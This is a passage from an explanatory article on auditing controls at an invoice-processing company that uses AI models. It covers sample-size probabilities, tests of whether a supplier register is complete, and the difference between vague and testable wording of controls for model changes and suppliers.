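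This response is useful because next year's auditor can test it. If the company had only "reminded staff of the policy," the same engineer could do the same thing again. The fix does not change this year's result because it came after the audit period ended.

#### Effect on the opinion

The auditor has to decide whether the controls gave reasonable assurance, in all material respects, that the company met its commitments. Because the hold on bank accounts worked throughout, the auditor would probably still issue an unqualified opinion and list the exception beside the control.

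The auditor would be more likely to qualify the opinion if the hold had been off for part of the spring, if all four changes had lacked a review, or if the unreviewed model had sent customers' money to the wrong place. Auditors have a lot of discretion over whether to qualify an opinion. QuesTek's auditor did not qualify its opinion, even though it found that almost every high-severity vulnerability had missed its deadline.

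### How much a sample can miss

The auditor could inspect all four model changes, but for many other controls tests only a sample of items. Suppose the company's supplier register lists 40 suppliers, including ordinary ones such as payroll and office software. The control requires a review of every supplier once a year, and 2 of the 40 have had no review.

If the auditor picks 5 suppliers at random, the chance that the first is not one of the two is 38/40. If it isn't, 39 suppliers remain, of which 37 have had a review, so the chance for the next is 37/39. The chance of missing both unreviewed suppliers is therefore

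38/40 × 37/39 × 36/38 × 35/37 × 34/36 = 0.76

The same calculation gives the other figures in the table. The last column shows what happens if only one supplier has gone without a review.

| Sample size | Chance of missing both, if 2 of 40 lack a review | Chance of missing it, if 1 of 40 lacks a review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76% | 88% |
| 10 | 56% | 75% |
| 25 | 13% | 38% |
| 30 | 6% | 25% |
| 40 | 0% | 0% |

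"No exceptions noted" from a sample of 5 suppliers is weak evidence that the company reviewed every supplier. The same result from a sample of 25 is much better evidence, but the sample could still easily miss a single neglected supplier.

Readers often can't do this calculation for a real report. QuesTek's auditor describes many tests as covering "a sample" of employees, changes or releases, mostly without giving the size. The list of exceptions includes two sample sizes, both small (four former employees and six systems). A customer who relies on a particular control can ask the company how many instances the auditor tested and how many there were in total.

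The figures also assume that the auditor chose the sample at random. If the company chose the five suppliers, it could have picked five with good files, and the percentages would mean nothing.

An auditor could improve on a purely random sample of the supplier register by checking every high-tier supplier and sampling the rest. Any missed review would then be for a supplier that could do less damage. With only 40 entries, checking them all would not take much longer. QuesTek's auditor, for example, inspected "the entire population" of security incident tickets. Sampling makes more sense for something like automated builds, which may run thousands of times a year.

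The right sample size varies by company, so the peer reviewers in the Journal of Accountancy's report treat identical sample sizes across an audit firm's clients as a warning sign.

### Suppliers missing from the register

Even a test of all 40 entries in the supplier register would miss a supplier that isn't listed. To test the register's completeness, auditors have to start with evidence of suppliers in the company's systems and accounts, then look for each supplier in the register.

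CC9.2 does not mention completeness, but other AICPA guidance supports testing for it. One point of focus under CC7.1 covers detecting unknown or unauthorised components. Another, under CC6.1, covers identifying where outsiders can access the company's systems and what types of data pass through those access points.

| Record | Suppliers it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lock files | Makers of every package in the application, including indirect dependencies | Editor plugins, build tools, models and datasets downloaded as files |
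| Outbound network logs | Hosted models, remote tool servers, download sites | Laptops on other networks, the real supplier behind a reseller |
| Payments and expense claims | Paid services, including subscriptions on an employee's card | Anything free |
| List of keys and access tokens | Services that the company can log in to, or that can reach its data | Components that need no login, such as the adapter |
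| Files loaded by the model servers | Publishers of models and adapters in production | Experiments on other machines |

Suppose the auditor takes one month of the outbound network log and finds connections to 34 outside organisations, 31 of which are in the vendor register. Of the other three, one is the server host under a different company name, one makes an editor plugin, and one provides a model API that a developer has been testing with real invoices. The API provider has received customers' bank details with no agreement, review or retention setting in place. The auditor would not have found this provider in the payment records, because the developer was using a free trial.

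A month of logs can miss a service that the company uses once a quarter, so the auditor should vary the month from year to year. The lock file may list several hundred packages, too many to register each maker as a supplier. The auditor can instead compare the file with the bill of materials, and check that the register includes the few packages that hold secret keys or can access customers' data.

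Compliance software does not by itself establish that a vendor list is complete. KPMG points out that a tool may confirm that encryption is on for every database it monitors, but somebody still has to establish that it monitors all the relevant ones. Likewise, a vendor dashboard can show that the company has reviewed every listed supplier even if some suppliers are missing from the list. QuesTek's auditor tested the vendor directory by inspecting the platform that holds it, and the description of the test does not mention comparing the directory with any other record.

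The company can run the comparison itself as a quarterly control. If it finds the developer's trial account in April and closes it within ten working days, the control has worked, and the auditor only has to check the quarterly records and repeat one comparison. If the auditor finds the account first, in July, the company will have a harder time explaining it to its customers.

### Controls that an auditor can and cannot test

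An auditor tests a control as it is worded, so a supplier missing from the register may not count as an exception. A company can meet the control "the company reviews every supplier in its register once a year" even if the register is incomplete.

QuesTek's report contains both vague and precise controls. One states that the company monitors its security controls and "addresses issues in a timely manner". The auditor inspected the monitoring platform and noted no exceptions. Another requires the company to remove former employees' access within one business day, and the auditor found that it had missed the deadline for two of the four people sampled. The second control produced an exception because the auditor could compare two dates, whereas testing the first required the auditor to decide what "timely" meant.

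The next table gives five of the invoice company's controls in both kinds of wording.

| Wording an auditor cannot test | What is missing | Wording an auditor can test |
|---|---|---|
| The company regularly reviews its key AI suppliers. | How often, which suppliers, what a review involves | By 31 January each year, the head of security reviews every high-tier supplier and records the evidence read, the problems found and the decision. |
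| The company uses only trusted models. | Who decides, and how the servers know | Production servers load only files whose hash is on the approved list. The engineer who built a model cannot add its hash. |
| The company tests significant model changes. | What counts as significant, what the test is | Before any change of model, adapter or training dataset reaches production, the new version reads 1,000 past invoices and a second engineer approves the results. |
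| Staff monitor the quality of the hosted model. | Who, when, and what they do about a bad result | Every Monday an engineer runs the 200 test invoices, and opens a ticket the same day if a run and its repeat both have 16 or more errors. |
| The company keeps a complete register of suppliers. | What the company compares the register with | Each quarter, the security engineer compares the register with the lock files, a month of network logs and the payment records, and registers or blocks each unlisted supplier within ten working days. |

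Precise wording makes exceptions more likely, but choosing numbers the company can meet is a better way to avoid them than keeping controls vague. If blocking an unlisted supplier usually takes eight working days, promising ten will avoid the exceptions that a promise of five would produce every year. The deadline must also be reasonably short, because the auditor judges whether the control, as designed, could meet the criterion. A company that gave itself six months to block a supplier holding customers' bank details would struggle to defend that deadline.

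Under the current wording for model changes, the second engineer could still approve a poor result. If the company added a minimum score, such as 995 correct out of 1,000, the auditor could check the decision as well as the signature.
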